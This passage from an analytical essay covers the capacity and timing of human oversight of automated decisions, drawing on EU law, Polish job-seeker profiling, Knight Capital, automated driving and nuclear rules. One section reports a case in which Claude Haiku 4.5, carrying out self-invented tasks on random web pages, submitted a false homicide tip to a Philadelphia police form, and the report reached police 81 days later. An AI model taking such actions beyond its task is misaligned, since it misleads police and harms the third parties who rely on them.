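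Few oversight rules address staffing so directly. Article 26 of the AI Act, for instance, requires only "necessary support". Whether staff are sufficient depends on the workload, so a platform that doubles its decisions and keeps the same team may stop complying, even if its software and the team's training are unchanged. The duty to have sufficient staff also falls on the company that controls the workload, which makes it a possible model for other laws.

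The directive does not define "sufficient". It sets no ratio of staff to workers or decisions, no minimum review time and no method for calculating how many people a platform needs. It also uses the word for very different kinds of work. Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. If a platform with 50,000 couriers considered closing 2% of accounts each month, spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 cases would take 500 hours a month, or three to four full-time staff.

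The same platform might make a million automated job offers a day. No realistic team could check each one, so oversight has to mean looking for patterns, such as whether the software gives some groups of couriers worse jobs. The directive does not distinguish between the staff needed for this and the staff needed to review account closures. A platform could therefore defend its total headcount by pointing to a team of statisticians, even if the people reviewing closures had only a minute for each.

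Workers can ask for a review of automated decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Like California's insurance deadlines, this deadline limits how long people wait but does not guarantee a careful review. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives, who could ask about caseloads then.

Data protection authorities enforce these provisions and can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR. They have already dealt with token review under Article 22, so they may well read "sufficient" strictly. National lawmakers could also add a ratio or a formula, because the directive allows rules that are more favourable to workers. But if a country has missed the deadline, a courier there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

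### Complaints about online moderation

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, allows software alone to remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account. But if a user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Very small companies are exempt.

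The law leaves original decisions to software because there are so many to make. Platforms must send an explanation of each moderation decision to a public database. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed the 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, about 3.5 million a day. Spending 30 seconds on each would have taken about 29,000 hours a day, or nearly 3,700 eight-hour shifts.

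Like review on request under the GDPR, review on complaint works only if few people ask for it. At that 2023 volume, complaints about 1% of decisions would produce roughly 35,000 cases a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 370 shifts a day, which large companies could afford. If users contested 10% of decisions, reviewing their complaints would take as many shifts as spending 30 seconds on every original decision.

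A platform under that pressure could read "supervision" loosely and let software decide the complaints while qualified staff watch over it and examine only a sample. The DSA's preamble supports a stricter reading, since it refers to "human review" where platforms use automated means. But a preamble does not itself impose duties, and even the stricter reading leaves open how much of each complaint a person must read.

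The DSA's reporting duties are more useful. Platforms must publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took to decide. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also publish how many people work on content moderation in each official EU language. Outsiders can compare these figures to see, for example, whether complaints are growing faster than staff. The comparison is rough because the people who handle complaints may also do ordinary moderation, and the median time probably reflects how long users waited more than how long reviewers spent on each complaint. Even so, the figures would let outsiders spot a severe shortage of reviewers without suing.

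### California and Colorado on automated decisions

California's privacy regulator has also defined human involvement for significant decisions in fields such as employment, housing and lending. A human decision-maker must know how to interpret the software's output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

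Analysing the output takes more than glancing at it, so the definition should exclude a clerk who confirms a score every three seconds. But as under Article 22 of the GDPR, a business whose staff meet the definition avoids the rules on automated decisions, which gives it a reason to overstate what its staff do. Insurers can't avoid SB 1120 this way, because it requires a professional to make every denial.

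Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 that gave people an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review "if technically feasible", but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect. Colorado's hiring rules, which Staney describes, apply from January 2027. To rebut the presumption that a score influenced its decision, an employer needs evidence that includes how much time the decision-maker had. The rules therefore give employers a reason to record review time, which SB 1120 does not require. A separate Colorado law, HB 1139, covers health insurers, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

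| Rule | Who reviews | Minimum time per case | Limit on cases | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or competent health professional | None | None | Name and telephone number of the responsible professional; software open to inspection |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director, individually | None | None | None specified |
| Platform Work Directive | Trained staff with authority to override; a human being for account closures | None | None, but staff must be "sufficient" | Evaluation at least every two years |
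| DSA Article 20(6) | Appropriately qualified staff, as supervisors | None | None | Complaints, reversals and median decision time; moderation staff at the largest services |
| California privacy regulations | Person able to interpret the output and change the decision | None | None | Risk assessment by the business |
| Colorado hiring rules | The person who makes the decision | None | None | Evidence of time available, if the employer rebuts the presumption |

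## How many decisions people can review

A law that requires human review without limiting caseloads still runs into the limits of an organisation's review capacity, meaning how many decisions its staff can properly examine. A simple formula gives the number of reviewers an organisation needs:

reviewers needed = (decisions per day × minutes per review) ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

Suppose an agency decides 40,000 benefit claims a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing every claim would take 240,000 minutes a day. A reviewer who works eight hours might spend six of them, or 360 minutes, on files after breaks, meetings and training, so the agency would need 667 reviewers.

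If the agency employs only 40 reviewers, together they have 14,400 minutes a day, enough to examine 2,400 claims properly, or 6% of the 40,000. If the law requires them to approve all of them, they have 21.6 seconds for each claim. That is 18 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a denial, but barely enough time to open a file and find the relevant page.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how long a review should take, which the agency usually decides itself. At two minutes per claim it needs 223 reviewers, and at 21.6 seconds its current 40 are just enough. Because the law determines how many decisions need a review and the budget determines how many reviewers there are, the time per review tends to be whatever those two numbers allow.

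An agency could test whether that time is enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, suggests re-examining past cases with ample time and resources, then comparing the results with what overseers catch under their normal workload. If overseers miss many of the errors found in the re-examination, they probably need more time per case.

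### When the volume keeps doubling

Software can often handle twice as many claims if the agency pays for more computing power, but new reviewers take months to hire and train. The table shows how a growing volume of claims affects the same 40 reviewers.

| Claims per day | Reviewers needed at six minutes each | Time per claim with 40 reviewers | Share that 40 reviewers can properly examine |
|---|---|---|---|
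| 40,000 | 667 | 21.6 seconds | 6% |
| 80,000 | 1,334 | 10.8 seconds | 3% |
| 160,000 | 2,667 | 5.4 seconds | 1.5% |
| 320,000 | 5,334 | 2.7 seconds | 0.75% |
| 640,000 | 10,667 | 1.4 seconds | 0.38% |
| 1,280,000 | 21,334 | 0.7 seconds | 0.19% |

Steady hiring would make little difference. If the volume doubled every year and the agency increased its staff by 10% a year, after five years it would have 64 reviewers, and each reviewer would have 1.1 seconds per claim.

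Managers may not notice the decline, because they learn only about the errors that reviewers catch. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates the number of undetected errors by multiplying the volume of decisions by the error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 1% of the agency's decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Out of 40,000 claims, they catch 240 errors and miss 160. If the volume doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 30%, they miss 560 errors but still catch 240, so a monthly report on corrections would show no change.

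*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that people review less carefully when they have less time. When promotions reduced the hours examiners could spend on each application, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. These examiners still had hours for each file and presumably more experience than before, so the problem is not limited to reviews that last a few seconds. But a benefits agency cannot use this finding to estimate how many errors its reviewers would miss at 21.6 seconds.

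### Checking a random sample

An agency that can't examine every claim can examine a random sample properly. If one claim in 1,000 contains a certain error, each randomly chosen claim has a 0.999 chance of not containing it, and the chance that none of *n* claims contains it is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below 5% at 2,995 claims, so a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including the error at least once.

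The 40 reviewers can examine 2,400 claims a day, which gives them a 91% chance of encountering the error on the first day. They reach the required sample of 2,995 claims about a quarter of the way through the second day. The required sample hardly changes with volume, so 2,995 claims would still be enough if the agency decided 1.28 million a day. Repeated doubling of the volume is therefore much less of a problem for sampling than for reviewing every claim.

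Reviewing a sample of decisions can show that a system is faulty, but it misses most of the individual errors. If an agency decides 40,000 claims a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes 40 wrong decisions a day, and a 6% sample contains two or three of them on average. The others take effect unless the agency traces the cause and reopens the affected claims. Sampling therefore does not meet a legal requirement for a person to consider each case, such as California's rule on insurance denials. It fits Article 14 of the AI Act better, because that article requires effective oversight of a system and mostly leaves the method open.

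The figure of 2,995 also assumes that reviewers recognise the error whenever they see it. If they recognise it half the time, they need to check 5,990 claims. Even if they always recognise it, finding an error that affects one claim in 10,000 with the same confidence means checking 29,956 claims, which takes more than 12 days. Finding it once may not be enough, because a single wrong decision can look like an isolated slip.

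Reviewers can find an error by checking far fewer files if they know which group of claimants it affects. Suppose it affects a tenth of claimants with foreign pensions, who make up 1% of all claimants. Overall, it still affects one claim in 1,000. But if somebody already suspects that foreign pensions are a problem, one reviewer can check 29 files chosen at random from that group in less than three hours, with a 95% chance of finding the error.

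### Checking the doubtful cases

Many systems can estimate how confident they are in each result, so the agency could instead give its reviewers the 2,400 least certain claims. If most of the errors are among those claims, reviewers will correct far more than they would by checking a random sample. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, finds that the literature points towards selective human oversight of this kind. It lists as open questions when to bring in a person, which cases to prioritise and who should review them.

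Even selective review can require many people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, the benefits agency would need 262 reviewers for the first system and 198 for the second. The agency could not have predicted this difference from the systems' accuracy, so it would need to measure how much review each system needs before choosing one.

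When reviewers see only the decisions that the software rates as uncertain, they miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose the software mistakes a one-off back payment for regular income. It detects nothing unusual in these claims, rates its results as almost certain and sends none of them to a reviewer. Reviewers may decide the difficult claims they receive very well, so the agency's records suggest that oversight is working.

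The agency can reduce this risk by reserving some of its review capacity for random checks. If reviewers examine 1,800 doubtful claims a day and 600 chosen at random from the rest, they will have checked 3,000 high-confidence decisions after five days. That gives them a 95% chance of encountering at least one case of an error that affects one in 1,000 such decisions. However, reserving this capacity leaves 600 doubtful claims a day without review.

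The agency could also select cases by their consequences. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends human review of actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, and of those in which the system has low confidence. This would catch some mistakes the system makes with high confidence. But if the agency treats every refusal as high-impact and refuses 30% of claims, it needs 200 people to review 12,000 refusals a day.

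### One flaw repeated across every case

Now suppose that 400 officials decide the 40,000 claims without software, and that each gets 1% of them wrong. They make 400 mistakes a day, for many reasons. One official misreads dates, another is too strict about medical evidence, and some are too generous. A claimant who applies again may get a different official and a different answer.

Software with the same error rate also makes 400 mistakes a day, but they could all affect people who have two part-time jobs. Those people would get the same wrong answer each time they applied, and might get it at other agencies that use the same software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that when essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may be correlated. The paper discusses far larger disasters, but the same reasoning applies to a benefits office.

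A flaw that software repeats can also be easier to fix than officials' scattered mistakes. Once someone finds it, one correction can prevent it in all future claims, whereas retraining 400 officials takes months and may not work on all of them. Until someone finds it, however, the flaw does concentrated harm.

Case-by-case review is a poor way to discover a flaw that causes many wrong decisions. Each of the 40 reviewers properly examines 60 randomly chosen claims a day, and so sees about three of those wrong decisions in a five-day week. A reviewer might correct all three without realising that they have the same cause. Somebody would have to compare the corrections from all 40 reviewers. Other flaws cannot be detected from a single file. For example, if the software relies on a wrong record, the reviewer may consult the same record and confirm the mistake.

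The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how this can happen even when people review individual cases. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* describes a system, introduced in 2013, that scored applicants for fraud risk. Low scores led to automatic approval, and the authorities suspended payments to applicants the system flagged as risky. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why an application had received its score.

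According to *The ‘DPIA+’*, a paper on data protection and equality law, algorithms in the Dutch welfare system wrongly labelled people with dual nationality or foreign-sounding names as likely fraudsters. An official who opened one of these files would have seen a high score for an applicant who might or might not be honest. Comparing scores by nationality would have made the bias much easier to see. Spending more time on each file might have cleared more innocent people, but it would not by itself have revealed why the system kept flagging them.

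### Poland's 0.58%

Poland's employment offices, which used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, produced unusually detailed figures on time and overrides. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, the tool officially only advised a clerk, who made the final decision. It put 2% of people in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, where they could get hardly any of the usual help finding work.

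Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report the labour ministry's statistics. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The algorithm used 24 items of information to assign each person a category. It took eight from existing records, and the counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors changed the category the algorithm assigned in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

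The 5.2-minute figure is the length of the interview. Nobody seems to have recorded how long counsellors spent considering the result, but a counsellor who has talked to someone for five minutes has little basis for disagreeing with the computer.

Workload was only one reason for the low override rate. A counsellor who changed a category had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all such changes, which the ministry could then check. Changing the algorithm's result therefore took more time and invited more scrutiny than accepting it. Trust in the algorithm probably explains less, since 44% of staff in an official evaluation called it useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

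The 0.58% also understates how much influence counsellors had. They chose how to phrase the questions and which preset answers to tick, and job seekers could not see the options. A counsellor at one office described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third category whatever their score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, conclude that staff worked around the algorithm in ways that never appeared as corrections. Some of this may have helped job seekers, but it gave them little reliable protection because staff recorded no explanation and job seekers had no right of appeal.

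*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, proposes comparing override rates with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing it. If the Polish algorithm had put 5% of people in the wrong category, counsellors would have openly corrected at most one mistake in nine. If it had been wrong in 0.5% of cases, the same override rate could have come from excellent review.

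The true error rate is hard to establish because the whole method was doubtful. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on job seekers were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than the results of their analysis. These flaws affected everyone the algorithm scored. A counsellor could move one person to another category, but this did not change the formula used to score everyone else.

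Pressure from outside the employment offices ended the system. After a campaign by the digital rights group Panoptykon, Poland's human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. The court ruled against the law behind the system in 2018, and the government abandoned the system a year later.

Hiring more counsellors would have addressed only part of the problem. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, identifies factors in policy, organisation, professionalism and technology that shaped oversight. The Polish figures are good evidence that a formal power to override can go almost unused, but they do not show how much the volume of decisions contributed.

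### Review in software projects

Software projects keep better records, because their tools log who reviewed each proposed change and what they wrote. Review rates vary widely. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79.0% of the accepted changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

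The same study found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half compared with early 2024, even for changes without detectable AI. Reviewers may have had less time for everyone's work once AI increased the amount to review. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, though, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none.

### Twice the output and no more reversals

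Data from the company that He and colleagues studied seriously challenges the idea that less human review means worse results. Its developers proposed an average of 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Meanwhile, the share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though it should have if reviewers' comments had been preventing many serious defects.

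The researchers also checked whether developers were repairing defects instead of reversing them. In the week after an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature there, which defects would not explain. These developers seem to have been busier in general, without spending a much larger share of their time on repairs.

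The study is reasonable evidence that the company could do without some of its human review. It is weaker evidence that the lost review needed no replacement, because the share of changes checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%, and these tools may have caught the defects that people would otherwise have found. The study cannot show whether the human review was unnecessary or the AI reviewers made up for it, but either explanation counts against the assumption in some laws that a person must examine every output to keep quality up.

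Reversals are a narrow measure of quality, however, because they count only the changes that someone noticed a problem with and decided to undo. He and colleagues acknowledge that quality may have suffered in ways they did not measure, such as more incidents or code that is harder to maintain. The total number of reversals can also grow while their share of all changes stays stable, and the researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold. That increase may be acceptable to a software company that doubles its output, but a benefits agency that doubles its decisions at the same error rate wrongly refuses twice as many people.

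Errors are also easier to notice in software than in agency decisions. Faulty code may crash or annoy a customer, and much of the harm falls on the company that skipped the review. When an agency wrongly refuses a claim, the person harmed is the claimant, who may never appeal. To estimate its error rate, the agency would have to fully review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody contested.

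## How much time people have to intervene

An agency with plenty of reviewers still can't correct a decision if the effects are permanent by the time anyone notices the mistake. The limit here is the intervention window, the time in which somebody can still prevent or undo the effect. Human oversight can change the outcome only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

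The time needed to intervene includes the time the intervention takes to work. A driver who brakes a moment before a collision has reacted, but too late for the car to stop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to take these steps, but does not address whether they have enough time for all of them.

### One fast decision and a million slow ones

Suppose software at a chemical plant can dump a batch worth €1 million to prevent an explosion. It does this once a year, and each time it takes a fifth of a second. The volume is so low that an engineer could spend a month studying each case afterwards. But even a thousand engineers watching the controls could not stop the software from dumping a batch by mistake, because a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a signal.

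Suppose a lender's software refuses a million loan applications a year, and each refusal takes effect after 30 days. A reviewer has ample time to correct any one refusal. Spending six minutes on each would take 100,000 hours a year, the work of about 76 full-time reviewers, so the only obstacle is the cost of employing them.

More staff would therefore help the lender but not the chemical plant. The plant could make the software wait until someone had checked, but the explosion might happen first. Its engineers have to decide beforehand at what pressure the software may act. The US weapons directive's exception for "time-critical or saturation attacks" covers both speed and volume.

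### What a stop button can do

The AI Act requires a way to stop the system, and a provider can meet this requirement with a button that works in every test. At the chemical plant, such a button would stop the software from dumping the next batch but would not recover the one it had just dumped.

A stop button is more useful against harm that builds up over time. If faulty software refuses 100 applicants an hour, stopping it after one hour instead of ten spares 900 people. Pressing the button takes a second, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how long people take to notice the fault and become confident enough to stop the software.

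Stopping a system can also be dangerous. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and if a benefits agency switches off its payment software the night before payday, thousands of people may be unable to buy food. An overseer then has to weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of carrying on, which slows the decision when time is already short. The Act sensibly requires the system to halt in a safe state, but this assumes that every system has one.

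### Trading rules and the five-second alert

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. It sets no specific time limit for people to respond to the alerts. Firms must have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible", and the preamble softens this by referring to reasonable efficiency and expense.

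The five-second limit applies to the monitoring software. Regulators could set it because computers record when an event happened and when the alert appeared, so a firm can check exactly whether it complied. The time a trader needs to understand an alert depends on the fault, so nobody could set it in advance for every fault.

Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, but it cannot reverse trades that have already gone through. The regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down their algorithms without creating disorderly trading conditions, so its drafters recognised that a sudden stop can do damage.

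Other provisions rely less on human speed. Before using an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number and value of its orders. While the algorithm runs, automatic controls must block orders that are too large or priced outside set limits. After a predetermined number of repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. If staff are slow or confused, the system therefore stays off instead of trading until someone presses a stop button.

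The US market access rule, in force since 2011, sets no response time for people and relies instead on oversight in advance. It requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its order software for about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), published by the US market regulator, the SEC, reports that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server ran an old function that no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept buying and selling. From 212 small customer orders it produced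 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second.

Nobody could have reviewed those trades one by one, but disconnecting the software would have been enough to stop them. The SEC order shows how Knight's staff lost time at each step.

| Step | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Notice | From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault; they were not designed as alerts, and staff did not act on them before trading opened at 9:30 |
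| Understand | Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but in an account that mixed trades from several sources |
| Decide | Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident |
| Act | Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to them |

If we count from the first email, Knight had 89 minutes to intervene before the first of these trades. A person could have fixed the fault in that time, so speed alone does not explain the loss. Once the market opened, Knight lost about $10 million on average for every minute of confusion because the trading was so fast. If the trades came at an even pace, disconnecting after five minutes would have prevented almost nine-tenths of them.

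The main screen for monitoring risk gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so staff had to watch it and know the limits themselves. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. A control that blocked further orders at a preset limit would have worked even if nobody understood the fault, and the regulator penalised Knight partly for lacking one. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

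The EU's later alert rule would not have done much by itself. At Knight's average pace, about 7,400 trades would go through in the five seconds the rule allows for an alert, and the kill function could not have cancelled them. But if someone had understood the alert, they might have prevented most of the following 45 minutes of trading.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. When the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over, and it must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must keep driving, normally for at least ten seconds after the request, before it begins a stopping manoeuvre.

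At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The car must therefore be able to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after signalling the driver to take over.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds when the situation was not urgent. Typical times were well under ten seconds, and the slowest drivers might have been faster in an emergency. But a driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding the traffic.

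Ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all, and the regulation does not rely on drivers responding in time. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. Before an event the system knows about, such as the end of the motorway, the system must signal the driver to take over early enough that the car can still stop in time if the driver never responds.

They also required the car to check that the driver is able to respond. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and within another 15 seconds it asks them to take over. The AI Act has no comparable check on whether the overseer of a hiring or credit system is paying attention.

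Regulators could settle on a specific time limit because the system does one task on one kind of road, testers can try it on a track, and the car has a tolerable fallback if the driver doesn't take over. A car that can't change lanes may stop in its own lane with its hazard lights on, which is safer than driving on without a driver but still a risk to the traffic behind.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

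Nuclear regulators come closest to writing the time condition into their rules. In its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the British regulator ONR expects safety systems to start automatically when a fault develops quickly. The plant should then need no human action for about 30 minutes. Operators may step in earlier to help, but they should not be able to switch off a safety system that is working correctly.

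If a plant's safety case relies on an operator, the company has to compare the latest time a safety system can start with the time the operators will have finished their part. Engineers calculate the first, and specialists in human performance estimate the second. Suppose extra cooling must start within 50 minutes of the alarm. The analysis normally assumes that operators begin no earlier than 30 minutes after the alarm, however quickly they understand the problem. If opening the valves takes 12 minutes, they finish at 42 minutes, eight minutes before the deadline. If the cooling had to start within 40 minutes, the company would have to automate it or make a strong case for an exception.

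The 30-minute figure is a design rule, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR explains that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for each event and plant. In the guide, the time runs from the moment operators receive the signal, while the association of Western European regulators counts from the event itself. A rough number can evidently be useful if it leads designers to build plants that don't need hurried decisions.

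American guidance adds a test of whether people can consistently act in time. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2007, covers what staff must do by hand during a fire. If they succeed within the available time in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible but not necessarily reliable. It counts as reliable only if different crews can do it repeatedly under varying conditions. There should also be spare time in case staff meet smoke or a locked door, or have to correct a mistake.

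The NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2024) applies a similar test when a company wants operators to back up a digital safety system. The operators' action counts only if they can complete it in time and an evaluation shows that it is feasible and reliable. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to intervene, which seems closer to feasibility. A court might interpret the article's word "effectively" to include reliability, but the article does not require anyone to demonstrate it.

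These numbers and tests are possible because engineers can model how a reactor heats up, crews can rehearse accidents in a simulator, and each plant needs a licence. Serious faults are also rare, so volume is not a problem. Lenders have no physical model for predicting when a wrong refusal becomes irreversible, and a 30-minute rule for AI would be arbitrary in most fields. It would be easier to apply the nuclear requirement for proof, under which a company gets no credit for human action until it has shown that people can act in time. But ONR warns that time is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the main one.

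### A false tip reported 81 days later

Sometimes a system makes a mistake in seconds that nobody discovers for months. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case from 18 July 2026. The AI company Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form saying that it might have information about a killing.

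Anthropic notified the police of the false homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The time condition applies here as it did at Knight, but in days instead of minutes. Nobody could have stopped the model between filling in the form and sending it unless the company had made it wait for approval. Once the form was sent, the police could still have disregarded the tip at any time before a detective acted on it or contacted the victim's family. If a detective had done either within a week, Anthropic's warning would have come more than ten weeks too late. The spam label, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's oversight, prevented this.

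Anthropic had the records of what its model had done, but only the police could correct the effect. Anthropic therefore needed time to tell the police as well as time to notice the problem. Telling them can take a long time if a company first investigates or consults its lawyers. More staff could have helped, unlike at the chemical plant, because the evidence was available for weeks.

Rules can set deadlines for detecting problems as well as for reacting to them. Under the EU trading regulation, a firm's software for detecting market manipulation must be able to produce alerts by the beginning of the next trading day, or by the end of that next day if the process is partly manual. These alerts come far too late to stop a trade, but they prevent suspicious trading from going unexamined for months. A similar deadline for AI companies would have to depend on what their systems can affect, since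 a day may be too long for some mistakes and needlessly short for others.

### Whether reversible decisions need a fast human

A reasonable objection is that most of this matters only for irreversible decisions. If an organisation can reverse a mistake next week, nobody has to catch it within seconds. Krzysztof Wojdyło's reading of Article 14 follows this logic by allowing overseers to review reversible outputs afterwards. The nuclear rules also lend the objection some support. They assume that people make more mistakes when they have to respond at once, so a calm review later may well be better than an immediate decision.

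The objection works quite well for a refused loan. A lender that refuses an application on Monday can approve it on Friday, and an applicant who wanted a new car has lost very little. But if the applicant needed the money by Wednesday to buy a house, the seller may have found another buyer, and approving the loan on Friday won't undo that. The lender may not know about the deadline unless it asks on the form when the applicant needs the money.

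A lost job is harder to put right. A delivery app can reopen a courier's account in a minute and pay the missing wages, but by then the courier may have fallen behind on the rent or taken worse work. The Platform Work Directive gives the company two weeks to answer a request for review, which is a long time for someone without savings. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam waited about two years between the first court's ruling and the appeal. For a rejected job applicant, a review usually comes too late once the employer has hired somebody else. These people need a reviewer within days, though not within seconds, and calling the decision reversible makes it easy to overlook that deadline.

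A military strike can't be undone once it has killed someone, so human oversight has to happen before the weapon hits. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, commanders can usually wait until somebody has checked the intelligence, and any time pressure comes largely from the pace they chose. When a missile is approaching a ship, they can't wait, so they have to make their judgments in advance.

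## What counts as one decision when AI agents act

Reviewers have limited time for each decision and can intervene only until its effect becomes permanent. Both limits depend on what counts as one decision. A loan refusal is an easy case. The process begins with an application, ends with a refusal and affects one applicant, so a reviewer can open the file and change the result.

Oversight rules assume that every automated process contains identifiable decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR covers "a decision" with significant effects on a person. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers interpret a system's output and can override it "in any particular situation". The singular wording is weak evidence of this assumption by itself. The right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) is stronger evidence, because nobody can use that right without knowing which decision to contest. That can be hard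 to tell when an AI agent takes hundreds of steps.

### One vacancy in 425 steps

Suppose a company tells an agent to find candidates for a bookkeeping job, and 200 people apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists what recruitment agents usually do, including screening CVs, ranking candidates, interviewing them by chat, scheduling meetings and drafting rejection emails. In this example, the agent takes 425 steps.

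| What the agent does | Steps | Effect on applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the advertisement, including the experience required | 1 | Influences who applies |
| Posts it on three job sites | 3 | Influences who sees it |
| Reads and scores the applications | 200 | None until the agent uses the scores |
| Ranks the applicants and keeps the top 20 | 1 | Ends the chances of 180 people |
| Interviews the top 20 by chat | 20 | Provides the basis for eliminating 12 more |
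| Invites eight people to meet the manager | 8 | Gives them a chance of the job |
| Sends rejection emails | 192 | Tells people they are out |

The applicant ranked 57th wants to contest the decision under Article 22. The ranking best fits the term "decision" because it ended the applicant's chances. But the ranking only sorted the scores, and the scores followed from requirements that the agent had written into the advertisement. The company probably could not argue that the agent decided nothing because a manager chooses whom to hire, since the manager never considered this applicant.

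Article 14 is just as unclear about whether the output an overseer should interpret is the score, the ranked list, a chat transcript or the email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. In its example, a language model produces the text "process the refund", a planning component adopts this as the next step, and a tool then moves the money. Engineers can use this distinction to decide where to put controls, since each event can have its own. But the company can't use it to decide which of the 425 steps a person should examine, because a single step can contain all three events.

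### Reviewing every step

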